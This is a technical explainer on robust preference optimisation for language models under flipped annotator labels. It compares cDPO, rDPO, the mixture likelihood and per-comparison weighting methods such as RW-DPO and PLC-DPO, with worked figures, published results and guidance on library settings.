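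The mixture likelihood's average over flips differs from the clean DPO loss, so Chowdhury and colleagues call it biased as well. This bias matters little, because the mixture likelihood is the exact probability of the data under the flip model, and with enough data, maximising it still recovers the true margin.

rDPO pays for its unbiasedness with a need for more data, because each label carries less information and dividing by 1 − 2ε amplifies the random variation. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, for the same guaranteed quality, rDPO on flipped labels needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO on clean ones. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. The result assumes a known flip rate, a simplified model whose scores are linear in fixed features, and training responses that cover those features well.

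It also describes the model that minimises the loss, but real preference training usually stops after a limited number of steps. Im and Li (2026) derive guarantees for that case, for plain DPO and several related losses, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* The guarantees describe how generalisation worsens as the noise rate rises, depending on the distribution and amount of data.

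### How much weight each label gets

DPO's gradient weight is σ(−m). cDPO subtracts ε from this weight, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to it. Both constants are the same for every comparison in the dataset, regardless of who labelled it or how implausible the label looks.

The weight under the mixture likelihood is r − σ(m), where r is the probability that the label is right, given the model's current margin m. The log-odds of r are m + log((1 − ε)/ε), the sum of the model's margin and the evidence from one label. The cDPO weight, (1 − ε) − σ(m), has a similar form but uses 1 − ε as the probability that the label is right, even when the model's margin is strong evidence against the label.

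With ε = 0.1, the weights are:

| Margin m | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Mixture likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (model contradicts the label) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1 (model weakly agrees) | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 3 (model strongly agrees) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Under the mixture likelihood, a label's weight peaks at 0.5 when the margin is −1.1, then falls to 0.26 at −3 and 0.02 at −6 as the model's preference contradicts the label more strongly. Under the other three losses, the weight keeps growing. rDPO gives a flipped label on an obvious comparison even more weight than DPO does, but it also gives more weight to correct labels on similar comparisons and relies on them to counteract the flipped one.

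The same feature makes the mixture likelihood riskier when the model is wrong. Suppose most annotators favour longer responses regardless of content, and the model learns to do the same. When a careful annotator prefers a short, correct answer, that label will contradict the model, and training will treat it as a probable flip. At the start of training, every margin is zero, so every label has the same weight of 0.4. Labels are discounted only once the model has learned something, so whether the discounting helps depends on what the model learned first.

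To see how far any of this reduces the influence of a careless annotator, suppose that the two annotators from the earlier example, with flip rates of 2% and 30%, each label half of a set of obvious comparisons. Suppose also that the model already favours the better response by a margin of 3 on all of them. The table below adds up the sizes of the gradient weights on each annotator's labels.

| Loss | Flip rate used | Careless annotator's share of the total weight |
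|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 83% |
| cDPO | 16% for everyone | 72% |
| rDPO | 16% for everyone | 65% |
| Mixture likelihood | 16% for everyone | 65% |
| Mixture likelihood | Each annotator's own | 38% |

Under DPO, the careless annotator has most of the influence because wrong labels on obvious comparisons get the largest weights. Correcting the loss with the average flip rate of 16% reduces that share, but it stays above half. It falls below half only when the correction uses each annotator's own flip rate.

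rDPO and the mixture likelihood tie in this example because all the margins are the same size. For two opposite labels on the same comparison, both losses give the contradicting label the same multiple of the agreeing label's weight. At a margin of 3 and ε = 0.1 the multiple is 6.3, compared with 20 for DPO. The two losses differ when a dataset mixes obvious comparisons with close ones. The mixture likelihood gives obvious comparisons less weight, whichever way their labels point, so a few flips there can't drown out what the model could learn from harder comparisons.

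### Why three agreeing labels count as one under cDPO

The cDPO weight reaches zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε, which happens at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 when ε = 0.1. Beyond that margin the weight is negative, and training reduces the margin. In policy shaping, the 2013 method for combining a teacher's feedback, one "right" label adds the same 2.2 to the log-odds when the consistency C is 0.9. In effect, cDPO trains the model's probability for each comparison towards the one policy shaping would assign after a single label, starting from even odds.

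The two methods give different probabilities when several annotators label the same comparison. If three annotators agree and C is 0.9, policy shaping adds 2.2 to the log-odds three times, which gives a probability of 0.999. cDPO adds up three copies of the same loss, which does not move the minimum, so the probability remains 0.9. If two annotators agree and the third disagrees, policy shaping gives 0.9, while cDPO averages the targets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 to get 0.63.

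Part of this difference is reasonable. Policy shaping assumes that one answer is right and calculates how likely each answer is to be the right one. The Bradley-Terry model allows careful annotators to disagree, so three matching labels don't prove that nearly everyone would agree. But that can't justify keeping cDPO's target at 0.9 however many people agree, because a hundred matching labels would be strong evidence that the comparison is clear-cut.

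A team that has paid for repeated labels should therefore combine them before using cDPO, replacing 1 − ε with a probability calculated from all the labels on each comparison. When the labels agree, the mixture likelihood's loss, unlike cDPO's, keeps falling as the margin grows, although its gradient becomes very small.

### What goes wrong when ε is too high

rDPO has a different weakness, which follows from its formula, L(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε). As the margin grows, L(m) approaches zero, but the subtracted term keeps growing, so the loss has no lower bound. With ε = 0.1, each further unit of margin lowers the loss by about 0.125, and at a margin of 40 the loss is −5. The gradient weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10% and 2 at a flip rate of 40%.

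A large model that can memorise individual comparisons can lower its rDPO loss indefinitely by increasing the margin on every recorded label, including the flipped ones. The loss averaged over flips has a lower bound because reversed copies of a label would push the margin back, but most preference datasets have only one label per comparison and so lack those copies. DPO also favours larger margins on every label, but its gradient, unlike rDPO's, fades as they grow. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their proof by assuming that the model's parameters are bounded. In practice, short training runs and low learning rates have to limit the margins instead, and it makes sense to watch the average margin for growth that doesn't level off.

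Overestimating ε causes the same trouble even when the model memorises nothing. If a share q of the labels on some kind of comparison favours one response, rDPO and the mixture likelihood both look for a margin at which

σ(m) = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With a true gap of 4 and a true flip rate of 10%, q is 0.886. Setting ε to 0.1 gives a corrected probability of 0.98, which is right. Setting it to 0.05 gives 0.93, a margin of 2.6, which is too small but still better than no correction. Setting it to 0.2 gives 1.14, which is impossible for a probability. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and the rDPO gradient keeps increasing the margin without ever shrinking to zero. The mixture likelihood also increases the margin, but its gradient weakens as the margin grows.

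For rDPO, then, it is safer to underestimate the flip rate than to overestimate it, which is a strong reason not to take ε from the often-repeated claim that 20% to 40% of preference labels are wrong. Overestimating ε in cDPO does a different kind of damage, because it lowers the ceiling on the margin. At ε = 0.3 the ceiling is 0.85, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.7, even for comparisons on which everyone would agree.

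### Checking which formula a paper used

Some papers print the cDPO formula under the name rDPO, so the name alone doesn't show which loss a result is about. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes rDPO to Chowdhury and colleagues but defines it as (1 − ε) times the DPO loss plus ε times the loss on the reversed label, which is label smoothing. Chowdhury and colleagues' rDPO subtracts the second term instead of adding it, then divides the result by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.1, for a label that the model supports with a margin of 3, the cDPO gradient has a weight of −0.05 and reduces the margin, while the rDPO gradient has a weight of 0.17 and increases it.

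The paper reports slightly better results for "rDPO" than for DPO, with average scores on its chatbot benchmarks of 42.0 against 40.7 for Llama 3 8B and 20.3 against 19.9 for Mistral 7B. If the experiments used the printed formula, these results are evidence about cDPO. They are weak evidence in either case, because the confidence intervals on one of the benchmarks extend about two points each way. The training labels also contained no human errors to correct, because a reward model chose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt.

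You can tell the cDPO loss from the rDPO loss by the sign of the second term, or by calculating the loss at a large positive margin, where cDPO's rises and rDPO's becomes negative.

### Tests of cDPO and rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues compared the losses on film reviews and on chatbot dialogue. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested cDPO, but not rDPO, on Plasma Plan, a dataset of step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film. In the table, "uncorrected" means DPO, except in the reinforcement-learning row, where it means an ordinary reward model.

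| Test | Measure | Uncorrected | cDPO or smoothed | rDPO or unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 40% flips | Mean reward | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Film reviews, 40% flips, reward model and reinforcement learning | Mean reward | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Dialogue, GPT-2 Large | Improvement in win rate | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | Improvement in win rate | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |
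| Plasma Plan, no added flips | Win rate | 83.2% | 76.0% | Not tested |
| Plasma Plan, 10% flips | Win rate | 83.0% | 73.4% | Not tested |
| Plasma Plan, 20% flips | Win rate | 81.5% | 71.7% | Not tested |
| Plasma Plan, 30% flips | Win rate | 79.6% | 70.6% | Not tested |

In the film-review test, GPT-2 Large had to write positive completions for the opening words of IMDb reviews. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward. The researchers generated four completions for each opening, paired them up, and kept only the pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. They trained on 10,000 of these comparisons after reversing each label with probability 0.4. rDPO scored 0.99 at every checkpoint from step 200 onwards, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. Plain DPO fell as low as 0.72 partway through training and ended at 0.88.

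This is good evidence that rDPO works when its assumptions hold, but the test conditions favoured it. The flips were random by construction, and the filter had removed the closest comparisons. Training also made only about 1.6 passes over the data, which left little opportunity to memorise individual labels. According to the sample-cost formula, 10,000 labels with 40% flips are worth only about 400 clean ones. Since rDPO still matched training on clean data, the task must have been easy to learn. A flip rate of 40% is also well above any plausible estimate for human annotators.

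In the two film-review tests, smoothing lowered the score with DPO but raised it when PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, tuned the language model using a separately trained reward model. One likely reason is that a reward model mainly needs to rank responses correctly, because reinforcement learning can pursue higher rewards even when the gaps between them are small. In DPO, the margin measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, so a ceiling on the margin (only 0.4 when ε = 0.4) also limits how much the model can improve.

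The dialogue test used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, with whatever errors its human annotators had made. The true flip rate was unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried rDPO with ε at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on test comparisons. They then used the same value for cDPO. Language models judged each trained model's responses against the ones the annotators had chosen, and the table shows the improvement over the model before preference training.

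rDPO came first with both models, and cDPO came last. This is the more relevant result for real data, although it has gaps. The researchers chose ε to suit rDPO and did not tune it separately for cDPO, and they report no variation between training runs. The best value of 0.1 was also the lowest they tried apart from plain DPO, so a smaller one might have done better still.

For Plasma Plan, the researchers paired human-written plans with plans by PaLM 2-L, a Google language model. PaLM 2-L also labelled each pair with the probability that one plan was better, and later judged the results. The researchers trained a smaller PaLM 2 model on about 60,000 comparisons and measured how often its plans beat those of PaLM 2-L on 861 test goals. cDPO used each comparison's probability in place of a fixed 1 − ε, so this was not a pure test of one flip rate for a whole dataset.

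cDPO was already 7 points behind DPO with no added flips, so flips were not the main cause of its poor results. When the flip rate rose to 30%, DPO lost less than 4 points and cDPO lost more than 5. The researchers also adjusted cDPO's probabilities using the known flip rate, ε, but this barely helped, giving 73.3%, 72.1% and 71.9% at the three noise levels. Each result comes from a single training run, but a gap of 7 to 10 points in every condition is hard to attribute to chance. cDPO also trailed DPO when the researchers repeated the comparison without added flips on two sizes of Gemma, another Google model.

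*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* offers an explanation, which is that predicting preferences accurately and writing good plans are different tasks. cDPO was the best of the losses at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer, especially for plans from models that hadn't contributed to the training data. DPO's accuracy fell from 94% on familiar kinds of pairs to between 62% and 66% on unfamiliar ones. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, however, cDPO matched the stated preferences so closely that its most probable action remained one that was common in the data but had a low reward. DPO exaggerated the preferences and moved its probability to actions with high rewards, and this exaggeration helps a language model that always writes its most probable text.

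The size of the penalty depends on the labels. Many of the Plasma Plan probabilities were well below 1, which kept cDPO's maximum margins low. On Reddit summaries with their original pairs, where most probabilities were close to 0.5 or 1, cDPO won slightly more often than DPO against PaLM 2-L, 23.1% to 22.9%. cDPO also did better than DPO when the researchers trained one model on helpfulness and harmlessness data together, scoring 72.7% to DPO's 71.6% on helpfulness and 72.4% to 70.3% on harmlessness. Those two sets of preferences often conflict, so fitting either one too strongly hurts performance.

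All the cDPO runs used the same penalty strength β as DPO. A lower β would let the model change more within the same ceiling on the margin, so part of cDPO's disadvantage may come from using a β chosen for DPO.

### When smoothing helps for other reasons

Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained reward models with the same smoothed loss in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). They sorted comparisons by how strongly an ensemble of ten reward models supported the recorded label, then trained a new reward model on the top tenth alone. With ordinary labels, the training loss quickly fell to nearly zero while the loss on held-out comparisons rose. Softer labels kept the training loss above zero and clearly improved the model.

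These labels were the least likely to be flipped. In a separate validation set, GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on about 96% of the most strongly supported comparisons. Smoothing must therefore have helped mainly by preventing overfitting. According to Wang and colleagues, the new reward model had been learning superficial patterns that were enough to separate such easy pairs.

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, treat the smoothing rate as a trade-off between bias and variance in the gradient. With no smoothing, the gradient from a single label is right on average but varies a lot depending on which response the annotator happened to choose. At a rate of 0.5, both possible labels give the same gradient, so there is no variance, but the label has no effect. If p is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response, a rate of 2p(1 − p) minimises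 the gradient's mean squared error.

Unless the answer is certain, this rate is above zero even if nobody makes a mistake. It is 0.5 for a toss-up and 0.21 at a score gap of 2, where p is 0.88. So cDPO could work best at ε = 0.2 on a dataset with no flipped labels. The formula also smooths close calls more than obvious comparisons, which one rate for the whole dataset can't do.

### Setting ε in training libraries

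The most widely used implementation is in TRL, an open-source training library from Hugging Face. Its current guide, *DPO Trainer*, lists rDPO as the loss type `robust`. The `label_smoothing` setting holds the flip rate and accepts values from 0 up to but not including 0.5. The default is 0, so selecting `robust` without changing this setting gives plain DPO. The guide describes 0.1 as a typical value.

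The setting's name is misleading, because rDPO does the opposite of label smoothing. Its effect has also changed between versions. According to an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, setting `label_smoothing` above zero turned on cDPO. The current guide no longer lists cDPO and describes the setting as applying to rDPO and an unrelated loss called EXO. An old training script that sets `label_smoothing` to 0.1 and leaves the loss type at its default may therefore run as plain DPO in a newer version. The similarly named `label_smoothing_factor` is one of the library's general training options and has nothing to do with flipped preferences.

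PyTorch's own DPO loss also has a `label_smoothing` setting with a default of 0, which the documentation describes only as encoding uncertainty about the labels. The code follows an earlier version of TRL, so the setting probably gives cDPO. The safest approach in any library is to read the few lines of code that calculate the loss, or to check the library's output for one comparison against a hand calculation. With ε = 0.1 and a margin of 3, the loss should be 0.05 for DPO, 0.35 for cDPO, −0.33 for rDPO and 0.15 for the mixture likelihood.

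TRL's list of losses doesn't include the mixture likelihood, but it takes only a line or two of code. The calculation should add the two terms in log space, because σ(m) can round to zero when the margin m is very negative.

A flip rate of 0.1 is a reasonable first value for rDPO if the team has no measurements of its own, because it did best in the dialogue test and in theory needs only about 1.6 times as much data. A team that has tested its annotators on obvious comparisons should use that estimate instead, and choose the lower end of the plausible range. The cDPO correction may help when training a separate reward model, but in DPO it did worse than no correction in most of these tests, so any cDPO run should be compared with a plain DPO run. Of the three methods, only the mixture likelihood gives less weight to labels that are implausible under the model, but neither set of experiments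 tested it.

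## Finding and down-weighting doubtful comparisons

The mixture likelihood gives less weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, but it assumes the same flip rate for every comparison. Several newer methods give each comparison its own weight or flip probability. They don't require annotator identities, so they also work on public datasets that omit them. Most use the margin m, which DPO already computes, so they add little computation to training. These methods can clearly improve a model trained on flipped labels, but the evidence that they do so by finding the flips is much weaker.

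### How RW-DPO sets a weight

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, replace the shared 1 − ε in the flip formula with a separate weight w for each comparison. The weight is the probability that the label passes on the true preference, and it can take any value from 0 to 1. Under their method, RW-DPO, the probability of the recorded label is

wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m) = 1/2 + (w − 1/2)g, where g = 2σ(m) − 1

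The quantity g measures the agreement between the model and the label. It is 0.76 at a margin of 2, zero at a margin of 0 and −0.76 at a margin of −2.

A weight of w = 1 gives ordinary DPO. At w = 1/2 the probability is 1/2 whatever the margin, so the label has no effect on training. Below 1/2 the gradient reverses, and w = 0 is equivalent to training on the flipped label. Setting every weight to 1 − ε gives the mixture likelihood again.

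A free weight for every comparison would be too flexible on its own. The likelihood would be highest with w = 1 for every label that the model agrees with and w = 0 for every other label, and training would only confirm what the model already preferred. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty for lowering a weight, which depends on u = −log w:

penalty = λu − u²/(2a) up to u = aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that

The penalty is zero at w = 1 and rises steeply at first as w falls, with slope λ. For a mild disagreement, lowering the weight would improve the likelihood by less than it would add to the penalty, so the weight stays at exactly 1. The slope then falls to zero, so a very low weight can drop further without increasing the penalty, and even a complete reversal has a finite penalty.

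Training alternates between the weights and the model:

1. Train with plain DPO until the margins carry some information.
2. Divide each margin by a robust measure of how spread out the margins are. Margins grow during training, so a threshold on the raw values would catch more and more comparisons.
3. Starting from w = 1, keep that weight if the scaled margin is at least −c. Otherwise, set w = s(1 + |g|) / (2|g|(1 + s)), where g comes from the scaled margin and s is the current slope of the penalty. Repeat until w settles.
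4. Update the model using these weights and the unscaled margins, then return to step 2.

The threshold c sets the initial slope, λ = e^c − 1. Luo and colleagues used c = 0.85 in their language-model runs, so λ was 1.34. If the margins have a spread of 1, a label with a margin of −0.8 keeps its full weight. A label with a margin of −2 gets a weight of 0.66, which settles at 0.64 as the slope falls, and its gradient weight drops from 0.88 under DPO to about 0.07. With these settings no weight can fall below 0.54, so training can remove nearly all of a doubtful label's influence but never reverses the label.

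The method worked well in simulations with a simple linear model. When flips occurred only on comparisons with a true score gap of at least 3.5, RW-DPO lowered the weights of 95% of the flipped comparisons and only 0.8% of the others. With random flips, the mixture likelihood had an average relative error of 0.385 in estimating the true preferences, compared with 0.381 for RW-DPO, 0.406 for rDPO and 0.632 for DPO. So when errors are random, one well-chosen flip rate does almost as well as a weight for every comparison. However, Luo and colleagues tuned all the methods on clean validation labels, which few real projects have.

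### Discarding, ignoring, predicting and reversing

Partway through training, ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, ranks all comparisons by loss and drops a preset share with the highest loss, usually 20%. Each comparison therefore gets a weight of 0 or 1, so this step can remove a flipped label but can't correct it. ROPO also adds a term to the DPO loss that reduces the gradient for contradicted labels. With the usual setting, the gradient weight peaks near a margin of 0 and falls to about 30% of that peak at a margin of −4.

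*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) introduces Hölder-DPO, which is designed to ignore extreme outliers. The influence of a flipped label includes an extra factor σ(m)^γ, where γ is a positive setting. With γ = 1, a label with a margin of −6 has a weight of 0.002, compared with 0.998 under DPO. Statisticians call a loss redescending if an outlier's influence falls towards zero as the outlier becomes more extreme. The paper proves that DPO, cDPO and rDPO are not redescending, but it doesn't list the mixture likelihood, which is redescending.

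Hölder-DPO can also estimate the share of wrong labels without a clean dataset. It assumes that a correct model would give flipped labels almost no probability, which fits misclicks on obvious comparisons but not flips on close ones.

Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), changes how training averages the loss over a batch. The batch loss becomes −β′ times the logarithm of the average of σ(m)^(1/β′), where β′ is another setting. In the gradient, each comparison's DPO weight is multiplied by σ(m)^(1/β′) divided by its batch average, so contradicted labels count for less. Fujisawa and colleagues classify Dr. DPO as not redescending, but the formula they print for it implies a factor that shrinks to zero.

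In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) present FA-DPO, which uses a logistic regression to predict how likely each comparison's label is to have been flipped. The regression's inputs are the lengths of the responses, the probabilities that the language model gives them, and their implicit rewards. These inputs are the same whichever response won, so the regression learns which kinds of comparison are more likely to be mislabelled. The predicted flip probability replaces ε in the mixture likelihood. After a warm-up, training alternates between the regression and the language model.

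With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, a small model trained with FA-DPO agreed with 71% of clean test labels, compared with 52% for DPO. The test suited the method because Xu and colleagues used a logistic formula on similar features to choose which labels to flip, although they gave FA-DPO only the lengths. Their guarantee that FA-DPO recovers the clean preferences holds only if its model of the flips is right.

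*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) can reverse a label as well as discount it. It subtracts a running average from each margin, divides by a running standard deviation, and converts the result into three weights, for a clean label, a flipped label and a tie. The loss mixes ordinary DPO, DPO on the reversed label and a term that discourages large margins. A warm-up and a confidence factor keep training close to ordinary DPO until one of the three weights dominates. Because of the subtraction, a label with a below-average margin can look doubtful even when the model agrees with it. RW-DPO doesn't subtract the average, so a negative value always means the model disagrees with the label.

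### Win rates with flipped UltraFeedback labels

Luo and colleagues tested five methods on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels. They reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random and used each method to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, for two passes through the data. A reward model compared each trained model's responses with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good. cDPO and rDPO received the true flip rate, while RW-DPO and PLC-DPO used fixed settings.

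| Method | No added flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | Average with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 40.7% |
| cDPO | Not tested | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 36.8% |
| rDPO | Not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 54.1% |

rDPO recovered about half of what DPO lost to the flips, and cDPO made the loss worse, as it had in most of the earlier tests. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO did better on flipped labels than DPO did on the originals. The figures are averages over three runs, and the differences between these two methods are within the variation between runs.

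PLC-DPO had also done well in a wider comparison by its inventors, Cho and colleagues. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, they reported an average win rate of 60.5% against DPO trained on the same data, compared with 50.3% for Dr. DPO and 46.7% for ROPO. A method labelled rDPO came second with 55.5%, but the paper they cite for it is about correcting for response length, so this may not be a result for the rDPO loss.

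### Where the corrections went

Luo and colleagues had flipped the labels themselves, so they could check how much of each method's correction went to the comparisons with flipped labels. They measured the correction as the weight removed, 1 − w, for RW-DPO and as the weight on the reversed label for PLC-DPO.

| Labels flipped | PLC-DPO: share of correction on flips | RW-DPO: share of correction on flips | RW-DPO: flips given a lower weight | RW-DPO: lowered weights that were on flips |
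|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 31% | 24% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 31% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 30% | 50% |

PLC-DPO applied no larger a share of its correction to flipped comparisons than expected by chance, while RW-DPO applied 1.7 to 2.6 times the share expected by chance. The two methods won equally often, so a good win rate is not evidence that a method has found the errors.

The measurement was somewhat unfair to PLC-DPO because Luo and colleagues recomputed its weights from the final model, which had trained on every label twice and may have partly memorised the flipped ones. RW-DPO's weights came from the second pass, when the model had trained on each label only once.

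Cho and colleagues accumulated their own scores during training and got a better result. With 20% random flips, a flipped comparison had a higher flip score than an unflipped one 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But when they flipped what they call hard pairs, the figure was only 29% with 5% of labels flipped and 49% with 20%. How well PLC-DPO finds flips evidently depends a lot on the kind of flip.

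RW-DPO's results also suggest that finding flips was only part of its success. It left about 70% of the flipped labels at full weight, and in the runs with 30% flips, about 26% of the comparisons at full weight were wrong. Judging by the DPO results in the table, training on labels with 26% flips would give a win rate of about 38%, but RW-DPO reached 55%. The flips it caught were those that most strongly contradicted the model's predictions, which do the most harm under DPO, but that is unlikely to explain the whole 17-point difference.

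Both methods also helped when there were no added flips. After one pass through the original labels, RW-DPO had a win rate of 48.8% against the same two-pass DPO model, compared with 37.8% for DPO. With 30% flips, the gap fell from 11 points to 5. In a separate test without added flips, Cho and colleagues found that removing the reversed-label part of PLC-DPO lowered its average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%.

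Some of these gains could come from correcting errors already in UltraFeedback, where a separate reward model disagreed with 23% of the labels. But learning from better labels should also make a model better at predicting held-out preferences, and RW-DPO and PLC-DPO were worse at this. After two passes over data with 30% of labels flipped, they agreed with about 61% of clean test labels, compared with 65% for DPO and 67% for cDPO.

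A more likely explanation is that discounting contradicted labels removes resistance to changes the model is already making. Luo and colleagues note that discounting makes margins larger, so the model may move further from its starting point in the same number of steps. DPO's advantage over cDPO on written plans had a similar explanation.

### What one label can reveal

Even a perfect model couldn't identify every flip. Suppose that the true score gap between two responses is d, and that the label is equally likely to be flipped or not. The best rule is to call a label flipped whenever it goes against the better response. This rule is sometimes wrong because annotators who make no errors still choose the lower-scoring response with some probability. Luo and colleagues show that the lowest possible error rate is

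1 / (1 + e^|d|)

This is 50% at a gap of 0, 27% at a gap of 1, 12% at a gap of 2 and 1.8% at a gap of 4.

Flips are usually less common than that, so any single flip is harder to identify. With ε = 0.1, fewer than half of the labels that go against a gap of 2 are flips. The best guess for each label at that gap is therefore that it was not flipped, which misses every flip. A contrary label is more likely to be a flip than a true preference only when the gap exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 here.

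Finding all the flips in a dataset requires much larger gaps, and the required gap grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 20,000 comparisons it is about 10, at which an annotator who made no errors would choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real comparisons are much less clear. If annotators made no errors, an agreement rate of 73% would correspond to a typical gap of about 1.7.

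No weighting method can overcome this limit with only one label per comparison. Flips on very close comparisons also do the least harm, since annotators would have split almost evenly anyway. The most harmful failures occur when the gap between the two responses is intermediate, because a flip then matters but one label is weak evidence of it.

### A model checking the labels it learned from

In practice the true gap is unknown, so these methods use the model's margin instead, which is learned from the same labels they are supposed to check. The check has to happen after the margins are large enough to be informative, but before the model has memorised the flipped labels and its margins agree with them.

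Luo and colleagues found that between 17% and 42% of the comparisons RW-DPO down-weighted were flipped after one pass, and between 24% and 50% after two. They used a less strict threshold in the one-pass runs, which may explain part of the difference. Cho and colleagues extended PLC-DPO's warm-up from 7% to 30% of training with 20% of labels flipped. It barely changed how well the method distinguished the flips, but the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%, so here too the win rate improved for some reason other than better detection of flips.

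Errors with a common cause are a more serious problem that better timing can't solve. Random flips tend to cancel out over many comparisons, so the initial DPO stage usually learns roughly the right preferences. A bias that many annotators share, such as favouring longer responses, doesn't cancel out, and down-weighting the correct labels that contradict it strengthens the bias.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that RW-DPO can stay close to a bad starting point of this kind. In some of their simulations, the chance of a flip depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The angle between the learned and true directions of preference was 9° with fully corrected labels. With 20% of labels flipped, it was 24° for DPO and 22° for RW-DPO; with 40% flipped, it was 58° and 59°, respectively.

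The likelihood doesn't show which labels to trust, because it stays exactly the same if you reverse every label and replace every w with 1 − w. RW-DPO favours the recorded labels only because it starts training from them and penalises reversals. This is a sensible default when most labels are right, but it provides no independent check on them.

### Hard comparisons with correct labels

A label that contradicts the model can also be correct, with the model not having learned it yet. In the UltraFeedback runs with 10% of labels flipped, 76% of the labels that RW-DPO down-weighted were correct.

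ROPO takes a bigger risk because it removes such comparisons completely. In one test by Liang and colleagues on Reddit summaries, 40% of the comparisons it discarded did not have flipped labels. Ranking by the ordinary DPO loss would have raised that share to 66%. Because its quota is fixed, ROPO also discards a fifth of a dataset even if every label is correct.

This may be why ROPO's results varied so much in the tests by Cho and colleagues. On the Nectar dataset, it beat DPO 26% of the time when both methods trained on the original labels, and 69% of the time when both trained with 30% of the labels flipped. Cho and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset, so a lack of tuning could explain some of the poor results.

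*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that training on overly difficult examples, identified by their high validation loss, lowered the win rate by 9.4% in experiments with four models on UltraFeedback. Removing high-loss comparisons can therefore improve a model even if every discarded label was right, which is another reason not to infer from a higher win rate that a filter has found wrong labels.

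An average win rate can also hide worse performance on rare but important topics. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which filtering could remove because of one wrong label. To compensate, ROPO generates new responses to discarded prompts and treats the original responses as better. With Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, this raised the win rate by 1.6 points with no added flips, but lowered it by 0.4 points when 40% of labels were flipped.

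When half or more of the suspected errors are correct labels, lowering their weights is safer than discarding or reversing them. The suspected errors are also good candidates for a second human label. With 10% of labels flipped, RW-DPO lowered the weights of 13% of comparisons, and checking those would find errors 2.4 times as often as checking comparisons at random.

Down-weighting individual comparisons does much less to identify a careless annotator. Suppose RW-DPO lowers the weights of 31% of flipped labels and 11% of correct ones, as it did in the runs with 20% flips. It would then lower the weights of about 12% of the labels from the careful annotator, whose flip rate is 2%, and 17% of those from the careless annotator, whose flip rate is 30%. The other 83% of the careless annotator's labels would keep their full weight, although a quarter of them would be wrong.

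## Estimating the reliability of each annotator

We can tell little about an annotator from a single label, but over a few hundred comparisons a careless annotator disagrees with other people, or with the model, more often than a careful one. If the dataset records who gave each label, a method can use these disagreements to estimate a reliability η for every annotator and discount only the labels from unreliable ones. The estimates can be accurate under controlled conditions, but some of the best-known results come from datasets that don't identify the annotators.

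### Scoring annotators without an answer key

The basic method comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which showed how to estimate individual error rates in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Neither the answers nor the annotators' reliabilities are known at the start, so the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm begins with a rough guess. It then alternates between estimating each annotator's reliability from the probable answers and updating those answers using the reliabilities, until the estimates settle.

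Suppose two annotators, each with a reliability of 0.6, prefer response A, and a third with a reliability of 0.9 prefers response B. A majority vote picks A. Bayes' rule favours B. If the odds start even, each vote for A multiplies the odds of A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the vote for B divides them by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds of A end at 1 to 4, so B has an 80% chance of being right. EM then counts this comparison as 0.8 of a correct answer for the third annotator and 0.2 for each of the others. It does the same for all their other comparisons and recalculates the reliabilities from the totals.

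Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, joined per-annotator reliabilities to the Bradley-Terry model. In their method, Crowd-BT, the probability that an annotator with reliability η records a preference for A over B is

ησ(d) + (1 − η)σ(−d)

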